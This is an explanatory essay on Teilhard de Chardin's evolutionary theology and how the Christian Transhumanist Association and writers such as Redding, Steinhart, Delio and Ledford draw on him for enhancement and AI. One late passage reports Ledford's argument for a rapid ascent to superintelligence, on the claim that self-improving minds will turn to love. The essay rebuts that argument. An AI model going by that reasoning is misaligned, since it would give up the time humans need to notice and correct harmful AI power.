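# Teilhard de Chardin and the Christian Transhumanist Association

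## What did Teilhard teach, and what is the Christian Transhumanist Association?

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who described the history of the universe, from particles to human society, as one movement towards consciousness and finally towards Christ. The Christian Transhumanist Association is a small American organisation, founded almost sixty years after his death, whose members want Christians to use science and technology to change the human condition. It counts Teilhard among its forerunners.

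Teilhard became a priest in 1911 and trained at the natural history museum in Paris. He did much of his fieldwork in China, where he took part in the discovery of the Peking Man fossils in 1929. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), in Peking between June 1938 and June 1940. His Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish it, and it came out in French only after he died. The English edition of 1959 had an introduction by the biologist Julian Huxley, a friend who shared much of Teilhard's outlook but not his faith.

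### From matter to the Omega Point

Teilhard's system starts from the claim that people know from their own case that at least one kind of object in nature has an inner side. He complained that scientists had treated this as an isolated exception. Physicists had learned something about matter in general from radium, rather than dismissing radioactivity as the quirk of one abnormal substance. In the same way, he argued, human consciousness must be the strong form of a property that exists everywhere, so all matter has a "within", however faint, beside the "without" that physicists measure. He used the word "consciousness" for everything from the dimmest inner perception to human reflection, and did not mean that atoms think.

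Teilhard's rule of complexity-consciousness connects the inner side of things, their "within", to the outer. He held that, of any two living things, the one with the more developed consciousness will have the richer and better organised body. He read this as a direction in time as well as a correlation, with the universe passing from very many simple elements with a very poor within to fewer, more complex groupings with a much richer one. To explain what drives this change, he supposed that all energy is fundamentally psychic and has two components. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others of its own order, and "radial" energy draws it forward into greater complexity. He did not claim that this was a satisfactory solution. Huxley, more cautious still, thought in the introduction that it might have been better to call complexity a precondition of mind than its cause.

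In Teilhard's account, life climbed this scale gradually until the primates, in which evolution worked on the brain and left the limbs unspecialised. The next change was abrupt. Teilhard wrote that an animal knows, but a human being knows that he knows, and he called this ability of consciousness to turn in on itself "reflection". He compared the change to water boiling, when a little more heat turns liquid into vapour. Anatomy hardly changed, yet the result was a new state that produced abstraction, mathematics, art and reasoned choice. He added that a believer remains free to see a special creative act of God behind the visible change.

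Teilhard described the spread of reflection in terms borrowed from geology. Geologists divide the Earth into layers, from the metallic core through rock, water and air to the biosphere, the film of living things. Teilhard added the noosphere, a layer of connected human thought that covers the planet. He argued that because the surface of a sphere is limited, a growing population cannot keep spreading out, so people and ideas press upon each other and combine. Huxley pointed out that this outcome is unusual, since birds have split into some 8,500 species while humans have remained a single interbreeding species whose cultures increasingly mix.

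Teilhard saw this drawing together as a continuation of biological evolution. He knew this step was the most open to dispute, and called it the most decisive of the three choices on which his position rests. The other two, that life is no accident in the material universe and that reflection is a higher form of life, appear as theorems in a separate essay, *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*. A reader can accept both and still think that states, markets and telephones are merely things people make, with no evolutionary direction of their own.

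If the process converges, Teilhard argued, it must converge on something, and he named that centre the Omega Point. He thought individuals could not dissolve into it, because that would destroy the persons evolution had produced. "Union differentiates," he wrote, meaning that the cells of a body, the members of a team and above all two people in love become more themselves by being together. He believed forced union has the opposite effect, and in the Communism and National Socialism of his day he saw "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". He held that only love joins people by what is deepest in them, and since nobody can love an anonymous collective, Omega must be personal.

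Teilhard argued that Omega must also exist already, because love needs a partner who is there now and a merely future Omega could attract no one. He also argued that Omega cannot depend on the planet's survival, because people will not work for ever at something that perishes with the planet. He listed Omega's attributes as autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence, and held that it is both the last term of the evolutionary series and outside that series. Both arguments infer what must be real from what human love and effort need, and a sceptic will reject that inference.

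Teilhard's confidence also came from his Christian faith. In the book's epilogue, *The Christian Phenomenon*, he identified Omega with the God of Christian belief, the "Centre of centres", who enters the world in Christ and gathers it to himself. He admitted that he would hardly have dared to frame the hypothesis if he had not already met its living reality as a believer. According to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, a short account of his ideas, he was already writing of a "centre of cosmic spiritualisation" in 1917. He qualified the identification of Omega with God in a footnote to the epilogue, writing that Christianity, strictly speaking, confirms something in line with Omega but higher, an intimacy with God to which human beings have no claim by nature. Theologians call this grace, God's free gift, which raises people beyond what their nature can achieve.

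Teilhard used the term "ultra-human" for the higher, more united state that humanity may reach together, which lies between present humanity and Omega. Huxley explained the related word "ultra-hominisation" as a future stage at which humans will have transcended themselves so far as to need a new name. Teilhard compared the coming change to the birth of thought in a postscript that he added about ten years after finishing the book. In his view, individuals had once crossed the threshold of reflection, and the species was now moving towards a second, collective threshold.

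Teilhard was not consistent about whether humanity will reach its goal. In the body of the book he wrote that it must, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". In the postscript he denied that success is inevitable, since chance and human freedom both have a part in it. He still thought that large numbers improve the odds and that, for a Christian, the incarnate God guarantees the outcome.

### Transhumanism, secular and Christian

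Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The Transhumanist FAQ 3.0, a standard statement of the secular movement, singles out eliminating ageing and greatly increasing intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Much of this is human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires.

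The same technology can restore a lost ability or enhance a healthy person. In *Should we live to be 500?* (2018), Religion News Service described research by Stephen Helms Tillery, a neuroscientist at Arizona State University, that may lead to a robotic arm controlled by thought. Such an arm would restore lost function to an amputee. Helms Tillery saw no reason why the technique could not also connect people to computers more generally, which would be an enhancement for a healthy user.

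The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a transhumanist as someone who advocates using science and technology to transform the human condition. Its definition of a Christian transhumanist adds that the transformation must be "consistent with, and as exemplified by, the discipleship of Christ". The two kinds of transhumanist may therefore want the same machines and medicines but differ over where the goal comes from. A secular transhumanist starts from human wishes for longer life and greater powers and trusts applied reason to fulfil them, while a Christian one starts from God's purposes for the world, sees technical work as taking part in them, and judges that work by the life of Christ. The Association accordingly says it most opposes any transhumanism that would lift up some people at the expense of others.

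Its general definition is broad, however. It requires no view on ageing or enhancement, so a vaccine researcher who had never heard of transhumanism could meet it.

### The Association's record

The Christian Transhumanist Association's account of its history begins on 6 June 2013, when Micah Redding, a software developer, posted a sign-up form. On 7 July (7 June according to the Association's wiki), he published a call for interest, and 24 other people signed a statement in response. In April 2014, Redding, Christopher Benek and Dorothy Deasy took on the legal work. The state of Tennessee recognised the Association on 15 May, with Redding as executive director and Benek as chair of the board.

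Benek later recalled, in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Letter from Our Board Chair*, that he had called Redding to propose founding the association as a visible alternative to secular transhumanism. According to the official history, Redding had put out his own call more than eight months before Benek joined the discussion. Perhaps Benek was referring to the founding of the legal body, which grew out of the conversation described in the history.

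The Association launched publicly in February 2015 with a month-long membership campaign that brought in about 14 founding members. In October it announced its first major donation, $1,200 for a project supplying infant warmers, and in December it obtained federal tax-exempt status. It released its statement of principles, the Christian Transhumanist Affirmation, for public signature on 30 March 2016.

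In July 2017 the Christian Transhumanist Association (CTA) affiliated with Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association and one of the leading secular transhumanist groups. The Christian association's *CTA affiliates with Humanity+* lists other affiliates, including Alcor, which preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

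Two conferences followed, both at Lipscomb University, a Church of Christ school in Nashville. The keynote speaker at the first, on 25 August 2018, was Aubrey de Grey, an agnostic who campaigns for research to defeat ageing. The speakers at the second, on 19 October 2019, were the podcaster Mike McHargue and Liz Parrish, an advocate of genetic treatments for ageing. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Science, Faith, Future* advertised a conference discussion of whether AI would be "our friend—or our enemy". The history records no later conference. By August 2026, the headline at the top of the Association's website was *AI could remake the world—or end it*.

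Redding still leads the Christian Transhumanist Association. In March 2026 the association's leadership list, *The Leadership Team*, named him as president and executive director; Jonathan Gunnell, an Australian engineer, as vice-president; and Emily Hogan Redding, an accountant, as treasurer, a post she has held since 2014. It also listed seven other people.

It is hard to establish how many members stand behind these ten. The history gives no total after the founding members of 2015, and "member" now has two meanings, because the Christian Transhumanist Association offers a free membership, which amounts to its email list, and a paid one that carries a vote. The best outside indication is from 2018, when Religion News Service counted about 130 attendees and speakers at that year's conference, some of them not Christians, and described the Mormon association as larger. These numbers fit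 a discussion network and don't measure how many Christians share its views.

*Transformative Theology* describes the Christian Transhumanist Association as "an association, not a denomination". The association invites Christians of every tradition, as well as secular transhumanists, into the conversation. When asked what Christian transhumanists think about a topic, it usually answers that they almost certainly hold several opinions. Its leaders also come from different traditions. Lincoln Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, and Caleb Strom is an evangelical with Anglican leanings. Strom's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* sets out his own beliefs, beginning with the Trinity, sin and spiritual death, none of which appears in the Affirmation that all members share.

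### The five articles of the Affirmation

*The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation* is barely longer than a paragraph. In article 1, the members profess that God's mission includes the "transformation and renewal of creation including humanity", and that Christ calls them to take part by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. Most churches would accept nearly all of this, but the inclusion of death is unusual. Listing death alongside hunger presents it as an evil that people can work against, which leaves room for research on radical life extension without naming it.

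Article 2 is a commitment to growth in every dimension of human life (spiritual, physical, emotional and mental) and at every level from the individual to the world. This is the closest the text comes to enhancement. In an outline of its theology keyed to the articles, the Christian Transhumanist Association (2022) connects this commitment with a more ambitious religious belief, that God made human beings to imitate and become like God.

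Article 3 gives the justification for technology. Members regard science and technology as expressions of a God-given impulse to explore, and as a natural outgrowth of humans being made in the image of God, as the Bible teaches. The outline links this to the "Creation Mandate", God's command at the beginning of Genesis that humans fill the earth and govern it. The Association reads this command as a call to scientific and technical creativity.

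Article 4 provides the restraint by committing members to follow the two commandments that Jesus ranked highest, love of God and love of neighbour. In the outline, these stand for relationality, humility and compassion. The article gives no rule for particular cases, so two members could both appeal to it and still disagree about issues such as editing the genes of embryos.

Article 5, which joins the two sides, is the one that has changed. In the *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation (2016)*, members declared that technology, used deliberately and while following Christ, "will empower us to become more human". The current text presents this as a possibility, saying that technology "can empower us to grow into our identity" as humans made in God's image. *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?*, a theologian's article on Patheos, approved of the older phrase and drew attention to its use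 of "more human" rather than "posthuman", the term for a being that has left humanity behind. The new wording keeps that point, since the identity people are to grow into is still human. In both versions, technology has this effect only together with discipleship.

The Christian Transhumanist Association planned for such revisions. When it published the Affirmation, it called the text a "living document" and said it did not want legalistic agreement. The five articles mention neither Teilhard nor any particular technology. In its account of its own history, however, the Association credits Teilhard with anticipating the internet and the Singularity (a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee), and with inspiring secular transhumanism through his friendship with Huxley. Redding also claims him for the movement in an essay.

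## How do Christian transhumanists argue from Teilhard to enhancement and AI?

Micah Redding's essay on Teilhard, *The Jesuit Priest Who Believed in God and the Singularity* (2016), appeared on the technology site Motherboard three weeks before the Association released its Affirmation. Redding told the story of Teilhard's life for a general audience and credited him with breaking the ground for modern transhumanism. The essay is a magazine profile rather than a formal argument, but its case comes down to five premises:

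1. Evolution has a direction, towards greater complexity, interconnection and intelligence, and humanity is one step on the way.
2. The noosphere continues this movement through technology, from books and roads to a worldwide network.
3. The Omega Point, when the network "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence, is what people now call the Singularity.
4. Teilhard's thought passed through Julian Huxley into modern transhumanism.
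5. The Catholic Church, which once censored Teilhard, has quietly embraced his thinking.

Redding expects religious people to become more involved in transhumanist efforts. He suggests that non-religious people may have reason to welcome this, since the Singularity "could use a patron saint".

For the first premise, Redding points to the sequence from single cells to animals with brains, and then to beings who write and communicate over thousands of miles. He acknowledges that biologists in Teilhard's day disputed whether evolution has a direction, and that they still do. He then compares Teilhard's curve of rising complexity to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison uses a trend in the history of life to forecast the future of computers, but curves with the same shape can have different causes. Redding also suggests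 that an exponential curve "effectively" reaches infinity at the Singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on any given date, so he needs some further reason to expect a break.

The second premise gives the main reason for welcoming technology. If tools carry evolution forward, and God creates through evolution, then engineering is part of creation. This is a better argument for connecting people than for enhancing them, since Redding's examples are books, art, roads and communication networks, none of which alters anyone's body. Redding brings in enhancement only when he quotes Huxley on "man remaining man, but transcending himself". If he is right that Teilhard influenced Huxley, transhumanism has a Christian source and Christians have less reason to treat it as foreign, though this wouldn't show that its aims are good.

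The argument gets its religious force from the claim that the Omega Point is the Singularity and from Teilhard's identification of Omega with Christ, which Redding leaves out. If the Singularity is Omega, a technical event becomes the goal of Christian hope, and working towards it becomes a religious task. Unless the two are the same, Redding has shown only that Teilhard made some good early guesses about computer networks.

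The premise about the Church gives the argument authority. Redding reports that the last three popes had referred to Teilhard favourably, that Francis included him in *Laudato Si'* (an encyclical, or formal teaching letter), and that Benedict XVI described the Mass as an anticipation of the complete noosphere. But a pope can praise Teilhard's picture of a universe gathered into worship without approving of superintelligent machines, so this premise can at most reassure Catholics that Teilhard is safe to read.

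Redding also omits Teilhard's warning about the ant-hill. He describes connection and intelligence growing together but gives no test for telling a union of love from a forced one. A member of the Association has to turn to the two commandments in article 4 of the Affirmation for such a test.

### Consciousness as computation

Eight years before Redding's essay, Eric Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University, recommended Teilhard to transhumanists, most of them secular, in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008). He gave them five reasons to study Teilhard, including that Teilhard was one of the first to set out transhumanist themes and that his Omega Point influenced later transhumanists, many of whom did not know where the idea came from. Another was that Teilhard worked out his ideas inside Christianity, and so showed what a Christian transhumanism might look like.

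The other two reasons are political and don't depend on whether Teilhard was right. Steinhart thought conservative Christians had enough power to shut transhumanism down in the West, so its supporters needed to learn how to answer them and to find allies among liberal Christians.

Steinhart has better evidence than Redding on enhancement, because the passages he uses from Teilhard concern changes to bodies and brains, whereas Redding's examples concern the links between people. Teilhard expected that the discovery of genes would soon let people control heredity, and he called for "a nobly human form of eugenics", meaning the deliberate improvement of human heredity. He also wrote that thought "might artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself". Steinhart reads Teilhard as saying that evolution was blind until human beings could guide it, and that genetic engineering is a further step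 in evolution becoming conscious of itself.

Steinhart keeps Teilhard's rising complexity but replaces consciousness with computation. He measures complexity by the physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to generate an object from the shortest program that will produce it. An organism is deep because a long history went into making it, while a random string of digits is shallow because its shortest program just prints it out. Steinhart ranks computer X as more powerful than computer Y if X can simulate Y but Y cannot simulate X. According to his "Law of Complexity–Computation", more complex systems and more powerful computers emerge together.

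This allows Steinhart to drop Teilhard's "within", the mental life that Teilhard attributed to all matter. Steinhart calls that belief obsolete and denies that polymers, cells and sponges are conscious. He says computation began with networks of polymers, long molecules such as proteins, that regulated one another's production. His law is more precise than Teilhard's, but it ranks machines by what they can simulate and does not account for inner experience, which was Teilhard's starting point. The ranking also ends sooner than Steinhart needs, because it cannot place one universal computer above another. Any two can simulate each other, given enough memory and time.

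Steinhart also drops Teilhard's certainty that no disaster would end humanity early, for which Teilhard thought he had "higher reasons". He allows only some probability that humans, or some other civilisation, will reach the later stages. His view also differs from Redding's third premise, since he matches the Singularity of the futurist Ray Kurzweil with the formation of the noosphere and places Teilhard's own critical point later. Redding has life spreading through space after Omega, but Steinhart reports that Teilhard considered such expansion and thought it was a dead end.

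In the paper's boldest argument, Steinhart treats the soul as the program that runs in a human body, and resurrection as that program running again in the pleroma. Teilhard took this term from the New Testament and used it for the fullness in which persons reach perfection. Steinhart pictures it as a network of infinitely powerful computers beneath the level of matter. He argues that everyone will rise even if humanity fails, because some civilisation will probably enter the pleroma. In Steinhart's view, that civilisation will be able to simulate every lesser one, and both ethics and its own desire for complete knowledge will oblige it to do so. It will heed that obligation, so it will simulate humanity too and guide it upwards.

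A reader can doubt that an advanced civilisation must be kind, or that running a dead person's program brings back that person rather than a copy. Christians face a further difficulty, because the Church teaches that God raises the dead as an act of grace, while Steinhart gives that power to whichever civilisation learns to program the pleroma. Secular transhumanists may find his version easier to accept, but Christians could not adopt it without restoring God's role in resurrection.

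### Union or individual enhancement

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, founded the Center for Christogenesis, which promotes Teilhard's thought. Christogenesis is Teilhard's word for the continuing birth of Christ in evolution. Delio draws on Teilhard to welcome AI, but she rejects much of what transhumanists want from it.

In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), Delio asks why AI arose in evolution, what it does for people, and what they want from it during a climate crisis. She argues that AI can help restore the human bond with the Earth, but only if a renewed religion directs it. She considers whether AI is fake intelligence, as a plastic rose is a fake rose, or an extension of biological intelligence into a new medium. She favours the second view because the feedback and information-sharing that computing depends on also occur in living things.

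Delio developed the point in the spring of 2026, in the Center for Christogenesis' *AI, Wisdom, and the Awakening Noosphere*. She argues that AI extends the mind as glasses extended the eye, the telephone the ear, and cars the feet. This is a longer version of Redding's second premise. In a review of *Re-enchanting the Earth*, Betz notes that Delio's "AI" covers social media, robots, anything with a chip, and in fact most technology. A claim this broad is easy to accept but hard to apply, because it fits a telephone as well as a chatbot and gives little guidance about either.

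Delio also links the origin of AI to the violence of the twentieth century. She suggests that when Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether a machine could think, he was asking at some deeper level whether a fractured human mind could heal through a new medium. She cites no statement by Turing that supports this reading, and the rest of her argument does not depend on it.

Delio disagrees with transhumanists about who or what technology should improve. In the 2020 book, she called projects such as downloading brains and living without a body "shallow AI". She thought transhumanists had kept the Enlightenment's idea of a self-contained individual and only wanted to upgrade him. She preferred the "deep AI" of critical posthumanists such as Donna Haraway and Katherine Hayles. Posthumanism is a family of views that deny humans a special, fixed place, and these two writers hold that relations with other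 people, other species and machines make people who they are. Delio added Teilhard's convergence towards God to this view.

In *Transhumanism or Ultrahumanism?*, written for Delio's centre, Robert Nicastro explains the contrast by quoting Teilhard's distinction between "well being" and a hunger for "more being", which people gain by uniting with others. He calls better thinking a worthwhile goal, but objects to pursuing individual enhancement at the expense of other life and to separating the mind from the body. In his account, the ultra-human person uses technology to think with others and grows more distinct by doing so.

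Delio credits the distinction to Teilhard, although the movement she opposes took shape after his death. In the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, a June 2026 reply to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, she contrasted using technology to "escape or perfect the individual human body" with using it as a medium for a richer collective consciousness. She added that Omega is "not a technological singularity" but a convergence on "a personal center of love".

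She may have held the same view eight years earlier, though she sounded closer to Redding then. The Association's Christian Transhumanist Podcast posted an interview with her on 1 June 2018, and the notes to that episode, *Ep 39*, include her line "Jesus is like a new Big Bang. Jesus is the Singularity." The comparison with the Big Bang suggests that she meant a beginning, the first appearance of a new kind of humanity, rather than a superintelligent machine. Redding, by contrast, used Teilhard's word for the event that technologists call the Singularity.

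Delio welcomes AI on a condition that Redding's essay lacks. She holds that the noosphere will last only if it is organised by love rather than efficiency, and that without love the new technology would deepen the division it might have healed. She accepts that surveillance, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies need legal and political answers, but thinks a purely defensive response misses the larger change. Her practical advice, mostly about education, is that schools should stop treating AI as an intruder and form people who can live well with it. She told the publisher Sounds True, in *Ilia Delio*, that AI "can enhance what we are", but that people need to understand themselves and their own aims.

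Delio's contrast between enhancing individuals and extending the noosphere is easier to apply to the purposes of technologies than to the devices themselves. A brain implant that links its user to other people does both, so Delio would have to ask whether it made the user more loving, which nobody can easily answer in advance. The contrast counts more clearly against radical life extension, which does not by itself unite anyone. A member of the Association who wants to defeat ageing will find more support in article 2 of the Affirmation, which calls for growth in individuals as well as in communities, than in Delio.

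John Haught, a theologian sympathetic to Teilhard, raised a different worry in response to Delio at a webinar in December 2020. Streeter reports in *Transhumanism*, a summary of Delio's thought, that Haught did not want human uniqueness to disappear, by which he meant the ability to attend, understand, judge and act responsibly. The concern is fair, because a view that spreads thought and agency across a network can make it hard to say who is responsible for anything. Delio can reply with Teilhard's principle that union differentiates, but she then needs to keep persons distinct enough to love one another, and the language of nodes and hybrids makes that difficult.

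### A fast ascent to superintelligence

Delio thinks people must bring love to the machines. The blog Christian Transhumanism, apparently written by James McLean Ledford, instead predicts that sufficiently intelligent machines will develop love on their own. It explains his framework, "Original Christian Transhumanism", and his numbered axioms, sometimes in the first person and sometimes referring to Ledford in the third. Some of the wording is not his, since one post credits a manifesto to the chatbots Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, under the warning "Handle With Caution".

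Ledford spoke on Christian transhumanism at a conference in 2010, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *James McLean Ledford*. He signed Redding's statement of interest in 2013, became a founding member of the Christian Transhumanist Association in 2015 and sat on its first membership council. Members elected him to the board in March 2017, but he resigned the same year, and the Association's history lists no office for him since. His posts are therefore a former board member's opinions, not the Association's policy.

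In *OpenClaw* (5 February 2026), Ledford discusses an open-source framework that lets AI models run code, operate a web browser and remember earlier sessions. He likens the spread of such agents to the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared within a short geological period. In his comparison, freely available models are the oxygen and the ability to act is the new claw. He places the agents inside Teilhard's noosphere and claims that evolution is drawing them towards the Omega Point. He argues that selection favours usefulness at first but will later favour "communion", and that systems that stay separate from their users will fail.

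Ledford's timeline, which he calls "very conservative", puts a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superintelligence, in 2036–2038 and an Omega Point between 2046 and 2056. He gives no calculation for these dates. He also offers no evidence for the change in selection, and a company can profit from an agent that its users never come to love.

On 26 May, the day after the Vatican published the encyclical, Ledford argued for a fast transition to superintelligence in *A Rapid Acent to Superintelligence is Humanity's Safest Harbor* (2026). He compares the transition to walking over hot coals, which one does as fast as possible. He argues that a slow, regulated transition would prolong the most dangerous period, in which rival states and companies fight with powerful but incomplete AIs. In his view, governments cannot act quickly enough to prevent this fighting, but a single superintelligence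 could. He argues that it would be safe because the deepest structure of reality is the Logos, the divine reason that Christians identify with Christ, so any mind that improves itself far enough will discover that "domination is an epistemic defect" and turn to love.

The danger of competing AIs is serious, and recognizing it doesn't require any religious belief. Ledford's conclusion depends on the claim about love, which infers what a mind wants from what it knows. A system might understand why domination is wrong and dominate anyway, as people do. Even if perfect intelligence were always loving, a machine could gain the power to do enormous harm well before its intelligence was perfect. Ledford's plan gives up the time that slower development would leave to notice and correct this.

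Ledford does not mention Teilhard in the May post, though the convergence on Christ it describes resembles the February post's version of Omega. Teilhard gives this reasoning little support. He denied in his postscript that success was inevitable, and if human freedom can still ruin the outcome, intelligence alone cannot guarantee it.

### The other forerunners

Ledford and the Christian Transhumanist Association both draw on Francis Bacon and Nikolai Fedorov as well as Teilhard. In its history, the Association describes Christian transhumanism as a modern name for a 2,000-year-old stream of Christian thought and lists four thinkers who connect it to the present: Bacon, Fedorov, Teilhard and the American cosmologist Frank Tipler. Bacon, the English philosopher of science, hoped that research would greatly lengthen human life. According to the Association, Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox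 thinker, inspired the space race as part of his Christian hope for the end of history.

Tipler may have mattered most to the founders personally. According to the history, Redding and Neal Locke, a later vice-president, were among the early members who read his book *The Physics of Immortality* when it came out in 1994 and became Christian transhumanists. Tipler himself became a Christian later.

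Tipler had recast Teilhard's Omega Point as a theory of physics. As Steinhart explains it, the universe will one day collapse in a "Big Crunch", which will supply enough energy for computing power to grow without limit. The final computer, which Tipler calls the Omega Point, will then run an exact simulation of every person who has ever lived. Some of the Association's founders therefore first encountered Teilhard's ideas secondhand, in a form he would probably have rejected. Steinhart argues that Teilhard looked for a future beyond all material machines. He also points out that astronomers have since found the universe's expansion to be speeding up, which appears to refute Tipler's theory.

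The Association survived that result easily because its stated principles depend on neither Tipler's physics nor Teilhard. A Christian who believed that evolution has no direction could agree with all of them. In their guiding statements of 2013 and 2014, the founders said their purpose was to participate with God in the "redemption, reconciliation, and renewal of the world". They described humans as creatures who create and discover, and argued that the Christian duty to heal and feed people leads to scientific and medical invention.

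Bacon and Fedorov offer more direct support for longer life and the defeat of death than Teilhard does. Teilhard instead gives a worldwide network of minds, and therefore AI, a place in the Christian story. The Association can also use him to claim kinship with secular transhumanism, which it could not do with the commands to heal or to love one's neighbour.

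## Do Teilhard's own texts support that argument?

The most important step in Redding's argument is equating the Omega Point with the Singularity. *The Phenomenon of Man* gives him some support. Teilhard expected separate human minds to join in "a single thinking envelope" around the Earth, equivalent to a kind of super-consciousness. He thought this process led to a critical point beyond which nobody can see directly, which is close to what Redding says of the Singularity.

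But in a footnote Teilhard reserved the name Omega for the independent centre around which minds gather, not for this collective mind. Redding describes a network waking up, which is closer to a late stage of the noosphere. Steinhart put the Singularity at roughly that stage.

### Omega and the Singularity

*The desire to upload* (Villegas, 2023), a theology dissertation on digital immortality, defines the Singularity as a process in which computers design successively better computers until machines are many times smarter than people. The Singularity is therefore an event in history, with a before and an after, whereas in Teilhard's account Omega already exists.

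Teilhard considered the alternative. He wrote that anyone who accepts that new properties emerge when simpler things combine might imagine a "Soul of souls" developing at the summit of the world. It would form only in the extremely distant future and depend entirely on the physical energies that produced it. Apart from the distance in time, this is a fair description of an emergent superintelligence. Teilhard's arguments from love and from the death of the planet rule out both that distance and that dependence for Omega.

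He also wrote that the universe ahead of us takes on a face and a heart, adding in a note that it does so "not, of course, by becoming a person" but under the influence of a personal centre. Teilhard considered Omega's personal character essential, whereas a superintelligent machine could meet Villegas's definition without being a person, because the definition requires only intelligence.

The two ideas also differ in what drives the change. In the Singularity, machines improve machines. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, Teilhard de Chardin located the new phase of evolution in humanity's ability to unite into a collective whole. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he named two causes, the roundness of the Earth and the convergence of mind towards Omega. He thought machinery helped by freeing time and energy for research, and he looked forward to a world that spent more on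 giant telescopes and atom smashers than on bombs. Yet he thought that even scientists working together make only indirect and superficial contact with each other. By that standard, a faster computer would not bring Omega nearer unless the people using it came to love one another.

Popular accounts tend to leave out this difference. An article carried by the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, calls Omega "an obvious precursor" of Kurzweil's Singularity. It describes a worldwide network of machines in which human minds merge, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Teilhard foresaw the network, but he insisted that minds in Omega do not merge.

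His reasons for saying so bear on the transhumanist hope of uploading, or copying a mind into a computer. Teilhard asked what a person leaves to humanity at death. He thought Marxists would answer with ideas, discoveries, works of art and a good example, but he called all of this "only the shadow of ourselves". He held that Omega must keep the centre of each consciousness, which nobody can hand over like a coat or a torch, because "we are the very flame of that torch". An archive of someone's messages and recordings would clearly count as shadow. A full copy of the brain is a harder case, since Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, and on that view a perfect copy would preserve the centre too. Teilhard left no argument against that position, but his language of an incommunicable centre is hard to reconcile with a self that someone could duplicate.

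He also thought that Omega gathers in the dead. In animals, he wrote, death returns the inner energy to matter, while in human beings that energy escapes to Omega, as it has done one person at a time throughout history. The Singularity, by contrast, would not help people who died before it unless someone could reconstruct them. Teilhard's complaint that secular beliefs in progress "do not definitely eliminate death" sounds like the Association's first article. But in an appendix on evil he also called death "the essential lever in the mechanism and upsurge of life", and his remedy for it was Omega. He did not suggest that a longer lifespan could take Omega's place.

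The comparison is less clear on inevitability, partly because Teilhard wavered. According to a commentary in Koinonia, an Anglican and Eastern Orthodox journal, he believed in inexorable progress but knew that humanity could destroy itself. He expressed more doubt than this suggests in his chapter on the end of the Earth, where he offered two pictures of the last days. In one, science has conquered disease and hunger, hatred has faded, and the final convergence takes place in peace. In the other, evil grows alongside good, and humanity splits over whether to accept Omega, so universal love completes only the part that chooses it. He hoped for the first but admitted that the second fits traditional Christian expectation better. Kurzweil, by contrast, has written that evolution moves "inexorably" towards our idea of God without ever reaching it.

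Teilhard also expected an immense period, measured in geological time, between the modern Earth and the final one, and he warned readers not to expect to see the planet change within a generation. Ledford's date of 2046–2056 for the Omega Point has no basis in this timescale.

Teilhard's texts also don't support Redding's statement that life may leave the planet after Omega and colonise the universe. Teilhard did raise the possibility that people might invade other inhabited planets, or that the noospheres of two worlds might make mental contact, but he judged both too improbable to dwell on. He could hardly see the human body acclimatising elsewhere, because it is so closely adapted to the Earth, and he thought two thinking species were unlikely to reach comparable stages together, because the lifetimes of stars are so long. He concluded that humanity's outlet would be "in a psychical rather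 than a spatial direction". In the postscript he again denied that humanity was heading for an escape from death through space travel. Redding also gets the order of events wrong. Any contact with other worlds would have to come before Omega, because humanity's arrival there is the end of the world, when mind detaches itself from matter and rests on God. Teilhard called this an escape, which a reader used to science fiction might take to mean space travel.

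The secular transhumanist philosopher Max More, whose "extropian" view calls for perpetual progress, rejects Teilhard's Omega because it ends in convergence and union with God, Villegas reports. More read Teilhard correctly on this point, since Teilhard wrote that the outcome was "not an indefinite progress" but an ecstasy beyond the visible universe. But Villegas thinks More is wrong about his own movement, and that digital immortality is a final goal for transhumanists whether they admit it or not. That goal would still differ from Teilhard's union with God.

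### Where the word came from

Redding's fourth premise is that modern transhumanism descends from Teilhard through Julian Huxley. The word is older than either man's use of it, and its early history is largely religious. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (Dard and Moatti, 2016) begins with Dante, who coined the Italian verb *trasumanar* in the early fourteenth century for passing beyond the human condition to meet God. Humanity+'s *Report on the Meaning of Transhuman* also cites Dante's verb, along with T. S. Eliot's "transhumanized".

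The noun *transhumanisme* appeared in France in 1939. Jean Coutrot, an engineer who wanted to organise society on scientific lines, used it in a lecture at Pontigny, in Burgundy, on 28 May. Dard and Moatti find that he gave it three meanings in that lecture: a way of bringing different psychological types of people together around the truth, a stage in humanity's continuing change, and a name for all the varieties of humanism taken together. Only the second resembles the word's current meaning. In August 1939 Coutrot closed a letter to the surgeon Alexis Carrel with his "transhumanist" regards and called the new word indispensable.

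In 1940, the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of St Paul's transhumanism. He apparently took the word from Dante, according to *WD Lighthall*, a page on the Christian Transhumanist Association's wiki. In *The History of Transhumanism*, a 2015 note in the journal *Notes & Queries*, Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak suggested that Huxley might have come across the word in Lighthall's work while looking to replace his own phrase, "evolutionary humanism".

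In a 1949 essay on democracy, Teilhard defined liberty as giving each person the chance to "trans-humanise" himself, by removing obstacles and pooling the means required. The means could include technology, but the sentence is about political freedom. Redding reports Teilhard's use of the word correctly but omits this context. Teilhard later settled on "ultra-human", and Dard and Moatti think he may have wanted to distance himself from a word that Coutrot had already adopted for other purposes.

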